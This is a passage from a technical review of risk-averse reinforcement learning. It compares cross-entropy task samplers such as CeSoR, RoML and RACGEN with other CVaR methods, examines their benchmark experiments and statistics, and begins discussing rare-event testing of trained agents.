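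The comparison shows that not just any collection of hard tasks would suffice, but it does not isolate the effect of the cross-entropy update. The fixed list reflects the weaknesses of an untrained agent, never changes, and contains only five points in a continuous space, and RoML differs in all three respects. A list that the sampler renewed every few steps would have been a closer comparison.

Scores also can't show which of two samplers is closer to the tail. *Fast and Robust* (2025) reports that a newer task sampler, PDTS, beat RoML on CVaR in two of RoML's scenarios when both used the same underlying training algorithm. PDTS might have done better because it found harder tasks, or because it found a more useful variety of tasks that were no harder.

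### Measuring the threshold and the ranking

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) measures one part of the selection process separately by comparing two estimates of the tail threshold with an oracle value. One estimate is the plain quantile of the sample, and the other first smooths the sample into a continuous density. The paper attributes part of its method's better results to a more reliable threshold. The same check would be useful for CeSoR, whose threshold estimate is noisy at a risk level of 1%.

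Wen and colleagues check the ranking of tasks instead. They calculate the Spearman correlation between the difficulty that their model predicts and the true difficulty under the current policy. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of task $i$, and there are $n$ tasks without ties, the correlation is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. It reveals errors that an average return can hide, such as when a model gets the overall level of difficulty right but is wrong about which tasks are hard.

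But the correlation gives the tail no extra weight. Suppose a model ranks 100 tasks correctly, except that it swaps the five hardest with the next five, putting each of those ten tasks five ranks out of place. The correlation is still 0.998, even though the predicted worst 5% contains none of the right tasks. For a sampler aimed at the worst 5%, a more relevant measure would be the share of those tasks that the model correctly identifies, which is zero here.

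## Experiments that train one policy against rare bad conditions

In 2022 Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR on three simulated tasks of their own: a maze, a driving game and server allocation. They compared it with an ordinary policy gradient, which maximizes the average return, and with the CVaR gradient of Tamar and colleagues. CeSoR uses the same CVaR gradient, so any advantage over Tamar's method comes from the sampler and the soft-risk schedule. The policies were small neural networks, and the sampler knew the exact distribution of the contexts.

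### The Guarded Maze

In the maze, the agent loses a point for each step and gains points for reaching a target. The short route crosses a zone that the long route avoids. A guard is present in that zone in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average. The agent does not know beforehand whether the guard is there.

The average penalty on the short route is $0.2\times32=6.4$ points. If the detour takes eight extra steps, as in a grid version of the maze that Mead and colleagues use, the short route is 1.6 points better on average. The comparison changes when only the worst episodes count.

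| Share of worst episodes counted | Average payment on the short route | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 | 8 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 8 |
| 20% | 32 | 8 |
| 5% | 76 | 8 |

The experiment used a risk level of 5%, at which the tail of the short route contains only the largest quarter of the guard's charges. The charges follow an exponential distribution, so this quarter begins at $32\ln4\approx44$ and averages 32 more than that, or about 76.

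The ordinary policy gradient learned the short route and CeSoR learned the long one. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned neither route and never reached the target reliably.

The scoring rules help explain that failure. An untrained agent wanders, and its worst episodes are the ones where it receives a large penalty from a guard. The CVaR gradient therefore discourages entering the guarded zone. Once the agent stays out, its worst episodes are the ones where it never finds the target. In the 2022 maze only the first 32 steps are penalized, so all these episodes return exactly −32. These equal returns form the flat tail described earlier, where the gradient vanishes even if the agent sometimes reaches the target by chance.

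### Why neither half works alone

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents with only the sampler and with only the schedule. Both versions failed to learn the long route.

The sampler alone does not remove the flat tail. It can make the guard more frequent and its penalty larger, but an agent that wanders outside the guarded zone loses 32 points in every maze. These episodes all have the same return whichever contexts are sampled, so the gradient stays at zero.

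The schedule alone has the opposite problem. It starts by counting all episodes, which lets the agent learn from its successes, but while all episodes count, the short route is better. With the default schedule and 250 training steps, the share of episodes counted falls below 80% only after about 42 steps. The objective then favours the detour, but the agent may already take the short route almost every time. Because a policy gradient learns only from what the agent does, an agent that no longer tries the detour has no good examples of it to learn from.

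When the two are combined, the agent can learn from its successes while it practises in mazes with many expensive guards. Clipping the weights matters a lot here because exact importance weights would cancel the oversampling on average.

Suppose the agent takes the short route and the sampler responds by placing a guard in 95% of its mazes, with an average charge of 76. With exact weights, the average payment in the policy update is still 6.4. With weights clipped to between 1/5 and 5, and 20% of the batch drawn from the reference distribution, the average payment is about 22. Clipping raises the weights of the guards with the highest charges and cuts the weight of a maze without a guard from 16 to 5. At that average payment, the eight-step detour is worth taking even when the update counts every episode. CeSoR's success in the maze may therefore depend on a bias in its estimates. An ablation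 with unclipped weights could test this.

### Driving and server allocation

In the driving game, the leading car has a 0.002 probability of emergency braking each time it chooses an action. At a risk level of 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the comparison methods. The standard methods do learn to drive, so this result is better evidence than the maze result of how efficiently CeSoR uses its episodes. The sampler gives the agent many more chances to practise its response to emergency braking.

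In server allocation, CeSoR learned to keep five servers by default and add more when demand rose, while the standard CVaR gradient learned to run eight all the time. Peaks in demand are rare, but at a risk level of 1% nearly all of the worst episodes contain one, so the standard method gets little evidence that eight servers are wasteful in a quiet hour. CeSoR's early training also includes quiet hours, so it can learn when extra servers are unnecessary.

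In all three tasks, the danger is described by a few known numbers that the designers could supply to the sampler: the guard's frequency and charge, the probabilities of the leading car's manoeuvres, and the frequency of peaks. The results show that the method can work under those conditions with small networks, but not how it would perform with a large policy in an environment whose dangers no one has listed.

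### Filtering episodes and learning an adversary

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced in 2016, trained policies on the worst simulated conditions before CeSoR did. It treats a simulated robot's physical properties, such as mass and friction, as uncertain. Each round draws many sets of properties from a fixed distribution, runs an episode with each, and trains the policy only on the worst fraction of episodes, for example 10%. EPOpt needs no importance weights because it doesn't change the sampling distribution, but it also doesn't reduce the amount of simulation needed. It has to run 400 episodes to get 40 from the worst 10%, whereas a cross-entropy sampler tries to make more of those 400 useful.

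Another approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains an opponent to disturb the policy, for example by pushing a simulated robot off balance. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues proposed it in 2017. Mead and colleagues object that it is hard to say how much risk aversion such training produces. A stronger opponent makes the policy more cautious, but the opponent's strength does not correspond to a chosen fraction of worst outcomes.

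Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, established such a correspondence. Their adversary changes the probabilities of what happens after each action. It has a budget $\eta$, and it may multiply the probability of a next state by a factor $\delta_t$ no larger than the budget that remains. After the state $s_{t+1}$ occurs, the budget becomes

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})}$$

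The product of the factors along an episode therefore cannot exceed the initial budget. This is the cap on probability ratios from the earlier discussion of CVaR, applied across the steps of an episode. When neither player can improve, the agent's policy has the highest possible CVaR at risk level $1/\eta$. If the pair is within $\varepsilon$ of that equilibrium, the policy's CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

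In the driving game, a risk level of 1% gives the adversary a budget of 100, so it can raise the chance of an emergency brake at the first choice from 0.002 to 0.2. If the brake happens, the budget falls to 1 and the adversary can no longer raise the chance of a brake. If it doesn't happen, the budget grows to about 125, and the adversary can raise the chance at the second choice to about 0.25. By continuing this way, it can force a brake by the sixth choice. A cross-entropy sampler that adjusts one braking probability for the whole episode cannot control the timing this way, so some of its episodes will contain no brake and others will contain several.

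The adversarial method needs access to the simulator's internal probabilities, because its theorem requires that the adversary can read and change them at every step. A context sampler only sets the conditions at the start. Godbout and colleagues must also train two networks against each other, with several adversary updates for each update of the agent, whereas the cross-entropy refit only takes a weighted average. In their experiments, the adversarial method matched an established CVaR method at finding cautious policies.

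### The maze in later work

Several researchers have since reused the Guarded Maze, usually with changes that affect its difficulty. Mead and colleagues point out that the original is easier in one respect because it penalizes only the first 32 steps. An agent that wanders without reaching the target loses only 32 points, which is better than the worst 5% of outcomes on the short route. When training discourages the short route, the agent can therefore fall back on wandering, which gives it another chance to find the long route. Without the limit, a wandering agent can lose up to 161 points, so the short route is better than wandering even in its worst 5% of outcomes. An agent that has learned the short route is then more likely to keep taking it.

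Mead and colleagues removed the limit and trained each method with six random seeds. The standard CVaR gradient never learned to reach the target. CVaR-PPO applies PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, to only the worst episodes. Two of its runs learned the long route, one learned the short route and three never learned to reach the target. All six runs of return capping, their own method, learned the long route. If CVaR-PPO and return capping were equally likely to learn the long route, a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time. A single training run in this maze is weak evidence, because CVaR-PPO's results varied so much between seeds.

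The standard CVaR gradient is a weak baseline for reasons besides its blindness to success. Mead and colleagues note that it credits every action with the return of the whole episode and has no learned estimate of how good each state is. CVaR-PPO, which has neither problem, consistently learned the long route in the grid version of the maze at a risk level of 20%, without a sampler or schedule, although return capping needed only about half as many steps. CeSoR might therefore have a smaller advantage over a better training algorithm than over the standard gradient.

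Luo and Delage support the original diagnosis. They ran ten seeds of a maze in which the guarded square gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 30, and they attribute the standard CVaR gradient's failure to a flat tail. However, they used only 20 episodes per update and a risk level of 10%, so only the worst episode contributed to each update. Their own method reliably found the long route, while return capping found it in only some runs.

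A different explanation is that agents explore too little. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), crossing a guarded square costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if it is present, and the agent has to keep the cost below 5 in 95% of episodes. If the guard appears 15% of the time, crossing costs 4.7 on average, but it exceeds the limit 15% of the time, when only 5% is allowed. An existing risk-averse algorithm found the long route that avoids the square in 60% of runs, and in only 30% when the guard appeared 10% of the time. A version designed to try actions whose value is still uncertain raised these figures to 100% and 80%.

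The two explanations can both be right, since poor exploration can prevent some successes and a vanished gradient can prevent the agent from learning from those it does have. Return capping gives some evidence that poor exploration matters. Mead and colleagues found that the method did best in the maze when the cap started low. Every route to the target then earned the same capped return, so the agent had no reason to settle on the short route before it had discovered the other. With a high initial cap, the agent settled on the short route.

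Other risk-averse methods can also solve versions of the maze. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), three algorithms that apply a risk measure at every step, instead of to the whole return, all found the long path. The guarded square in that version was milder, since its reward could not fall below −20. In the maze experiments of *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), the agent plans by tree search, comparing possible futures before each move. A standard search had about 62 catastrophic outcomes, while two risk-sensitive versions had 1.3 and 0.

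### Training without control of the context

Much recent work on CVaR training aims to avoid wasting episodes without choosing their conditions. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a policy trained for average return with a cautious one. This suits problems that call for caution in only some states, such as a long drive with one dangerous junction, but it can fail where the two policies conflict. Mead and colleagues tested it on a simulated lunar lander that earns a random bonus for landing on the right. The bonus has an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. It averages about −70 in the worst fifth of cases, so a cautious agent should land on the left, but the mixture learned the policy that was best on average.

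*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) shows that a schedule can succeed without a sampler. The agent holds an option on several assets and chooses one of ten dates to cash it in. The payoff is the amount by which the highest asset price exceeds 100. In the main tests, 13 of 120 runs with the standard CVaR gradient collapsed, meaning the agent cashed in almost immediately. All prices start at the same value. If that value is 110, cashing in on the first date always pays exactly 10, so the returns are identical and the gradient is zero. With 20 assets, policies that wait can earn a CVaR of about 42.

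Their method, DIOS, gradually lowers the risk level from 100%, much as CeSoR does. It also learns from what the option would have paid on each of the other dates, which is possible because the agent's decision does not affect prices. This would not work in a maze, where an agent that takes one route learns nothing about what would have happened on the other. DIOS had the highest average CVaR in all 24 configurations, but its lead over Luo and Delage's method was statistically significant in only five, before any correction for making 24 comparisons.

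These comparisons don't show whether CeSoR is better or worse than the newer methods. Luo and Delage left it out because it requires control of the environment's randomness, and neither Mead and colleagues nor Jeong and Hong used it as a baseline. Leaving it out makes sense for methods meant for uncontrollable environments, but all three groups ran simulations, in which a program draws the guard's charge or the asset prices, and a sampler could have changed those draws. Luo and Delage suggest combining their method with CeSoR, as do Mead and colleagues.

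Choosing a benchmark is also difficult. Luo and Delage excluded two standard simulated robots because a policy could earn a high return by wandering near its starting point, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. Mazes with one risky square avoid that ambiguity, but the danger in them is unusually easy to describe and sample.

These experiments usually also make the probability of the bad condition known. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests what happens when an agent has to estimate it from data. A car can take a short route through three hazardous squares, on which it crashes in about 27% of drives, or a safe detour. The agent plans from a fixed set of observations. When it has few observations of the hazard, an agent that maximizes CVaR using its best estimate of the crash probability behaves unsafely. With five observations of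 each square, for example, there is a 21% chance that the data contain no crashes. An agent that considers a range of plausible probabilities chooses safely throughout. Lowering the risk level would not have the same effect, because an event with an estimated probability of zero does not appear in any tail, however small.

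## Experiments that train agents across many tasks

RoML and RACGEN, both from 2023, provide most of the evidence on how well a cross-entropy sampler works across a whole range of tasks.

### Adapting to a hidden task

In meta-reinforcement learning, each context defines a task, and the agent plays several episodes in one task without knowing which task it is. A robot may have an unknown body mass, for example, and has to find out from its first steps how hard to push. Its policy therefore depends on the history $h$ of states, actions and rewards in the current task as well as on the current state $s$:

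$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s,h)$$

With $K$ episodes in a task, the return is their average,

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{k,t}$$

so the episodes in which the agent is still exploring count as much as the later ones.

The standard algorithms differ mainly in how they use the history. VariBAD and PEARL, both from 2019, compress it with a neural network into a few numbers that represent the agent's current belief about the task. MAML, from 2017, uses data from the new task to take a few extra training steps. All three maximize the average return over tasks. RoML runs on top of a base algorithm like these and changes only which tasks it trains on. Greenberg and colleagues kept each base algorithm's own settings, so differences in results come from the choice of tasks, not extra tuning.

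### A bridge in the rain

The first test is a small navigation problem called Khazad Dum. The agent has 32 steps to reach a target, either by a short route across a bridge over an abyss or by a long route around the abyss. Rain makes the bridge slippery, which adds random noise to the agent's movements, and causes damage equal to three times the rain's intensity. The intensity varies between tasks and follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. Each task lasts four episodes.

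The agent loses 1/32 of a point for each step it spends far from the target, so it loses about one point per episode if it never arrives. The damage on the bridge averages 0.3 points, about the same as the penalty for ten steps. In the rainiest 1% of tasks, the rain's intensity averages 0.56 and the damage about 1.7 points, which is more than the agent would lose by never reaching the target. The rain has no effect off the bridge, so the agent can detect it only while crossing, and an agent that becomes cautious after a bad crossing has already lost points on it.

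Greenberg and colleagues trained each algorithm 30 times for five million steps at a risk level of 1%. VariBAD learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell. RoML took the long way and earned a higher CVaR and a competitive average return. CVaR-ML, the simpler algorithm that trains only on the worst tasks in each batch, also learned the long way but needed much more training, so the sampler sped up learning in this task but wasn't necessary for finding the safe route.

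### Twelve environments with simulated robots

The main experiments used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a two-legged "cheetah" that runs, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Depending on the environment, the tasks differed in the target speed or position, in body mass (from half to double the normal value), or in mass, head size and damping together. Three more cheetah environments each varied ten physical properties. After 30 training runs per algorithm, the researchers tested the agents on 1,000 tasks. The risk level was 5%, so the CVaR is the average over the worst 50 tasks.

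RoML raised the CVaR in all 18 comparisons, 12 with VariBAD as the base algorithm and six with PEARL. It raised the mean in only five. The table shows eight of the 18 comparisons, with the base algorithm's score before the arrow and RoML's after it.

| Robot and varying property | Base algorithm | CVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1072 → 1259 | 1558 → 1581 |
| Cheetah, target speed | VariBAD | −202 → −184 | −82 → −95 |
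| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1283 → 1378 | 1645 → 1580 |
| Ant, target position | VariBAD | −500 → −454 | −229 → −224 |
| Ant, three body properties | VariBAD | 1365 → 1368 | 1476 → 1472 |
| Cheetah, mass | PEARL | 1115 → 1186 | 1726 → 1553 |
| Cheetah, three body properties | PEARL | 800 → 808 | 1655 → 1437 |
| Cheetah, ten properties (first set) | PEARL | 1140 → 1141 | 1843 → 1783 |

The consistency is unlikely to be due to luck. If RoML made no difference, it would have an even chance of winning each comparison, and it would win all 12 with VariBAD alone about once in 4,096 attempts. The size of the gain varies from 17% for the cheetah with varying mass to almost nothing for the ant with varying body properties.

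RoML had little room to improve the ant's results. Under VariBAD, the ant's mean return was 1476 across all tasks and 1365 on the worst 5% (the CVaR), so no task was much harder than the rest. For the cheetah with varying mass, the gap between mean and CVaR was 486 points. With the third set of ten properties, the gap was 629 points, but RoML closed only 11 of them, so a wide gap does not guarantee a large improvement. Perhaps those tasks are hard for any policy, or the sampler did not find the ones that matter.

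The reduction in average return also varied. RoML with VariBAD had no reduction on the cheetah with varying mass. With PEARL and three body properties, RoML lowered average return by 218 points and raised CVaR by eight, a trade that few users would want even if they care mostly about bad cases.

The humanoid practised with heavy bodies more often than it would have under ordinary sampling. Greenberg and colleagues observed that it learned to cope with a heavy body by leaning forward, so that gravity pulled it along. This learned behaviour may be one source of the gains.

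### The failure of simple filtering

CVaR-ML, which had worked on the bridge, failed in every cheetah environment. When only the mass varied, its CVaR was 38, against 1072 for VariBAD. Its mean was also much lower, at 113 against 1558, so the agent had barely learned to run, rather than becoming too cautious. More training did not help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the cause is the small number of tasks left after filtering. At a risk level of 5%, the algorithm discards 19 of every 20 tasks, and a complicated algorithm such as VariBAD may need more varied data than the remaining tasks provide. The selection of unlucky runs, discussed earlier, may have made the problem worse.

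Milder filtering can work. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* tested a version that discards only the easier half of the tasks, with MAML as the base algorithm. It did better on the worst 10% of tasks than most of the other established methods in the comparison. On one of the walking robots, however, it took 35% more computing time than ordinary training, because the agent has to attempt a task before the algorithm can discard it.

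### Low return, regret and learning potential

The cross-entropy sampler samples contexts with low returns more often, whereas other selectors prioritize contexts in which the agent could do better or is likely to learn. The difference matters when some contexts give low returns under every policy, as would happen if a driving agent faced three kinds of weather and the weather alone determined its return.

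| Weather | Share of drives | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Fog | 15% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Violent storm | 5% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a context and the agent's own:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,C)=\max_{\pi'}V_C(\pi')-V_C(\pi)$$

where $V_C(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in context $C$. At a risk level of 5%, a perfect low-return sampler would draw only storms, in which the agent can gain at most five points. A sampler that seeks regret would draw fog, where perfect driving would raise the overall average by six points.

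Whether practice in fog helps depends on the risk level. The 5% CVaR depends only on the storms, so practice in fog cannot improve it. At a risk level of 20%, the tail is one quarter storms and three quarters fog, so learning to drive well in fog would double the CVaR from 30 to 60. If hopeless contexts are rare enough, a user of a low-return sampler can therefore avoid training only on them by choosing a less extreme risk level.

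PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, selects environments by regret. Since the best possible return is unknown, it trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus that of the main agent, the protagonist. A third network designs the environments and receives this difference as its reward. Impossible environments yield no reward because both agents fail there. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the antagonist performs, and the estimate is too low when both agents have the same weakness. The reward also doesn't depend on how likely an environment is under a reference distribution, so fog that occurs once in a million drives is rewarded as much as fog that occurs every week if the estimated regret is the same.

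Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced for games with randomly generated levels, estimates how much an agent can still learn from a level. It uses the errors in the critic's predictions. At each step, the error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward that the critic predicts in state $s$. The usual score for a level is the average size of weighted sums of these errors. During training, the algorithm sometimes draws a new level and sometimes replays an old one, preferring levels with high scores and levels whose scores are out of date. If an agent always earns zero in a storm and the critic predicts zero, the errors vanish and storms drop out of the training. A cross-entropy sampler would keep drawing them. On the other hand, a level whose outcome depends on luck keeps producing large errors even after the agent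 has nothing left to learn there.

Experiments with a simulated lunar lander show how selecting tasks too directly for low returns can hurt performance. The tasks in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* differed in engine strength, and those with weak engines were the hardest. Training on the harder half of each batch gave lower average returns than ordinary sampling. It was also among the worst methods on the hardest 10% of tasks, even though it favoured them. The paper attributes this to the agent meeting too many tasks it could not solve.

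Greenberg and colleagues compared RoML with PAIRED in the six cheetah environments, and PAIRED did far worse. With varying mass, PAIRED's CVaR was 438 and its mean was 662. These results are weak evidence about whether regret is a good target, because PAIRED also scored far below VariBAD, which does not select tasks at all. PAIRED ran with the settings from its own paper, whereas RoML used VariBAD's method for inferring the hidden task and VariBAD's tuned settings. CeSoR, the sampler for single policies, was at a similar disadvantage because it ran on PPO, which cannot infer a hidden target speed on its own. In the target-speed environment, CeSoR's CVaR was −2606, compared with −202 for VariBAD. A direct test would keep VariBAD and the task distribution fixed and change only the score the sampler uses to rank tasks.

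### A curriculum for heavy-tailed tasks

Koprulu and colleagues tested RACGEN, their combination of a curriculum and a cross-entropy sampler, on tasks drawn from heavy-tailed Cauchy distributions. The agent sees the context, so it doesn't have to infer the task, and oversampling some contexts is less likely to mislead it about how common they are.

RACGEN also differs from CeSoR in using the soft-risk schedule to control which episodes the sampler learns from, rather than which episodes enter the policy update. The sampler first fits all the episodes, including the successful ones, and only later concentrates on the worst. Koprulu and colleagues report that this sped up learning and improved the final returns.

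In the first environment, a point mass has to pass through a door in a wall to reach its goal, and an episode ends if it hits the wall. The context sets the door's position, between −7 and 7, and its width, between 0.5 and 14. Real doors are typically narrow and centred on position 3.5. The curriculum begins with wide doors near the middle. Late in training, the sampler mostly produced doors near position 5.4, further to the side than real doors usually are.

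The second environment is another lunar lander, in which gravity and wind vary. The comparison includes the curriculum alone and the sampler alone, so it can separate their effects.

| Method | Point mass (10 runs) | Lunar lander (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | fast start, then stalled | middling |
| Sampler only | fast start, then stalled | better than ordinary sampling |
| Curriculum only | better than ordinary sampling | worse than ordinary sampling on risky contexts |
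| Both (RACGEN) | best | best |

Adding the sampler to the curriculum improved results in both tasks. Used alone, the sampler improved results in the lunar lander but not in the point-mass task. It may have failed there because an untrained agent hits the wall at nearly every narrow door, and only the curriculum's wide doors give it successes to learn from.

In the lunar lander, RACGEN did better than the other methods in the bad and medium cases. It almost always returned more than −46, but some other methods reached the highest returns, above about 80, in more of the contexts. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that this is because RACGEN trains partly on difficult contexts and so practises less on easy ones. Even with this practice, its agent landed successfully only about 65% of the time.

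The tails in these experiments are less extreme than those of an unbounded Cauchy distribution. In the point-mass task, Koprulu and colleagues move any context outside the permitted range to its edge. With the door-position centre of 3.5 and scale of 0.7 used in their illustration of the problem, about 8% of doors lie exactly at one of the two ends. The hard contexts therefore pile up in a few places, which presumably makes them easier to practise.

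### What the significance tests counted

Koprulu and colleagues report very small p-values from Welch's t-tests, which compare two averages without assuming equal variances. In the point-mass task, RACGEN beat every other method with $p<0.0001$. They do not state in the main text whether each data point is a training run or a single test episode, but they describe the results as differences between distributions of returns, which suggests episodes.

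The result of a significance test can depend on whether its data points are episodes or training runs. Episodes from the same run share one trained policy, so they are not independent evidence about the training method. Suppose two methods each have five runs, with 100 test episodes per run. The runs' true average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and episode scores within a run have a standard deviation of 40. If the methods' observed averages differ by 10 points, a test that treats all 500 episodes per method as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0001. A test on the run averages gives about 0.18.

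If the lunar-lander tests did compare runs, a p-value of 0.0001 with five runs per method would require averages about 4.5 standard deviations apart. RACGEN came first in both environments, so the ranking may well be right, but the p-values alone are weak support for it.

The comparison included six other curriculum methods and measured returns under one fixed distribution of contexts. Most of the six were designed for other purposes, such as finding goals of intermediate difficulty or tasks on which the agent is making progress. Prioritized level replay, which did worse than ordinary sampling in both environments, scores a context without considering how often it occurs. SPDL and CURROT are the fairest comparisons because, like RACGEN, they steer their curriculum towards the test distribution. RACGEN uses SPDL as its curriculum, so comparing the two shows directly what the sampler adds.

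### Samplers that predict difficulty

The papers on two newer methods use RoML as a baseline. One of these methods, MPTS, from *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, predicts task difficulty with a small network, much as the method of Wen and colleagues does. It draws a pool of candidate tasks from the reference distribution and scores each by its predicted difficulty and the uncertainty of that prediction. The agent then attempts only the highest-scoring tasks.

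The size of the candidate pool implicitly sets the risk level. In the robot experiments with MAML, MPTS picked 20 tasks from 30 candidates, so it trained on roughly the hardest two thirds. A bigger pool limits training to a smaller, harder fraction of the tasks, but *Fast and Robust* reports that MPTS collapsed on one of the walking robots when the pool was eight times the batch. The selected tasks had become nearly identical. For instance, if difficulty rises steadily with a single property, the 20 hardest of 160 candidates all lie in about the top eighth of that property's range, and the agent gets no practice on the rest.

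PDTS, the method that *Fast and Robust* introduces, adds a reward for variety. It chooses the batch that maximizes

$$\sum_i\hat\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert^2$$

where $\hat\ell_i$ is the predicted badness of task $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance between tasks counts. An easier task can now win a place if it differs enough from the others. Instead of calculating an average prediction and its uncertainty, PDTS takes one random draw from the model's range of plausible predictions, which also makes the selection less repetitive. Its default pool is 64 times the batch, so without the variety term it would train on the worst 1.6% of tasks.

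*Fast and Robust* compared the methods, all using PEARL as the base algorithm, in two of RoML's cheetah environments. The table gives the CVaR over the worst 5% of tasks, with standard errors over seven runs.

| Varying property | PEARL alone | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three body properties | 847 ± 42 | 855 ± 35 | 945 ± 26 | 993 ± 26 |
| Mass | 1118 ± 51 | 1197 ± 59 | 1209 ± 45 | 1296 ± 41 |

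PDTS clearly leads RoML in the first row, by about three standard errors. In the second row the difference is 1.4 standard errors, and MPTS and RoML are practically level. RoML improved on PEARL by 8 and 79 points, close to the 8 and 71 points in the original 2023 experiments.

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* compared the methods in the same two environments, with ten runs per method. With varying mass, MPTS had a CVaR more than 9% above PEARL's and a mean about 10% above RoML's. The difference in means fits the 2023 results, in which RoML's average return in that environment was about a tenth lower than PEARL's. A predictive sampler seems able to help with the worst tasks without lowering the average return. *Fast and Robust* found that PDTS also speeds up ordinary learning in some cases. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, PDTS matched the best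 average return of ordinary sampling with 2.4 times fewer training steps.

The predictions used for these selections are fairly rough. In the lunar lander, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose above 0.6, then settled near 0.3 as training went on. The MPTS paper attributes such declines to the selection itself, which converges on similar tasks and leaves the model with less varied data. Rough predictions may be enough, since the method only needs to draw hard tasks more often than chance would.

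Both papers come from largely the same researchers at Tsinghua University, and both tested RoML only with PEARL, the base algorithm it had improved least. In the same two environments, RoML had raised VariBAD's CVaR by 100 and 187 points, but neither paper compared the newer samplers with RoML combined with VariBAD.

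## Testing finished agents and estimating how often they fail

Once training ends, the policy stops changing, so a context that is dangerous in one round is still dangerous in the next. Testers can therefore use the classical form of the cross-entropy method, with a fixed threshold and a large final sample. How they use it depends on whether they want to find examples of failure or estimate the failure rate.

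### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that differ in how they use the reference distribution.

| Task | Result | Use of the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any conditions in which the system fails | none |
| Most-likely failure analysis | the most probable failure | ranks the failures |
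| Failure probability estimation | the share of ordinary episodes that fail | supplies the importance weights |

In the earlier exponential example, suppose the agent fails whenever the context exceeds 4.605. The failure probability is then 1%, and the most likely failure lies just above 4.605, because the density falls as the context grows. A context of 50 is a valid result for falsification, although it would almost never occur in ordinary operation. Finding that failure doesn't help estimate the failure probability, because an agent that failed only above 49 would also fail at 50.

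A tester who does not know how often each condition occurs can still look for failures, for example with the optimization version of the cross-entropy method, which omits the weights. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) object that finding crashes alone gives engineers no basis for deciding which faults to correct first. Their sampler ranks dangerous scenarios by their probability in ordinary traffic. Although an accurate estimate of the failure rate requires an accurate reference distribution, they add that the sampler can find such scenarios efficiently even with an inaccurate one.

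### Danger scores

A search that records only crashes learns nothing from a batch without any, so testers define a danger score $f(C)$, which falls as the agent comes closer to failure. It takes the place of the return. The probability to estimate is

$$p=P_{\phi_0}\big(f(C)\le q\big)$$

where $q$ is the threshold for a dangerous episode. One common score for driving is the time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The score for an episode is the lowest value that occurs.

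A poorly scaled score can slow the search. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The usual way to turn such a rule into a number gives

$$\max(d_h-500,\;d_v-100)$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the two distances in feet. The rule is broken when the result is negative. At a horizontal distance of 2,000 feet, the score is 1,500 whether the aircraft are 80 or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the search has no reason to bring them to the same altitude. Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate scores of this kind. Rescaling the variables helps, but the tester has to know their ranges.

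### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling draws contexts from the reference distribution and counts the failures. With $n$ independent runs, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and a relative error of 10%, this gives

$$n\approx\frac{1}{10^{-5}\times0.1^2}=10^7$$

or ten million runs. They contain about 100 failures, and it is the number of failures that fixes the accuracy. An error of 1% would take 10,000 failures and a billion runs. If one run takes a minute, ten million runs take 19 years on one computer, or about a week on a thousand. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) applies the same formula to a probability of 1 in 10 million, for which a 10% error requires about a billion runs.

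In the exponential example, the cross-entropy method needs far fewer runs. The worst 1 in 100,000 contexts have values of 11.5 or more. With a selection fraction of 20%, four refits raise the mean of the sampling distribution from 1 to 12.5. About 1,500 runs from that distribution then give an estimate with an error of 10%. With 1,000 runs per refit, the total is about 5,500. However, this example has only one variable, which alone determines the outcome.

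### Early tests of aircraft and cars

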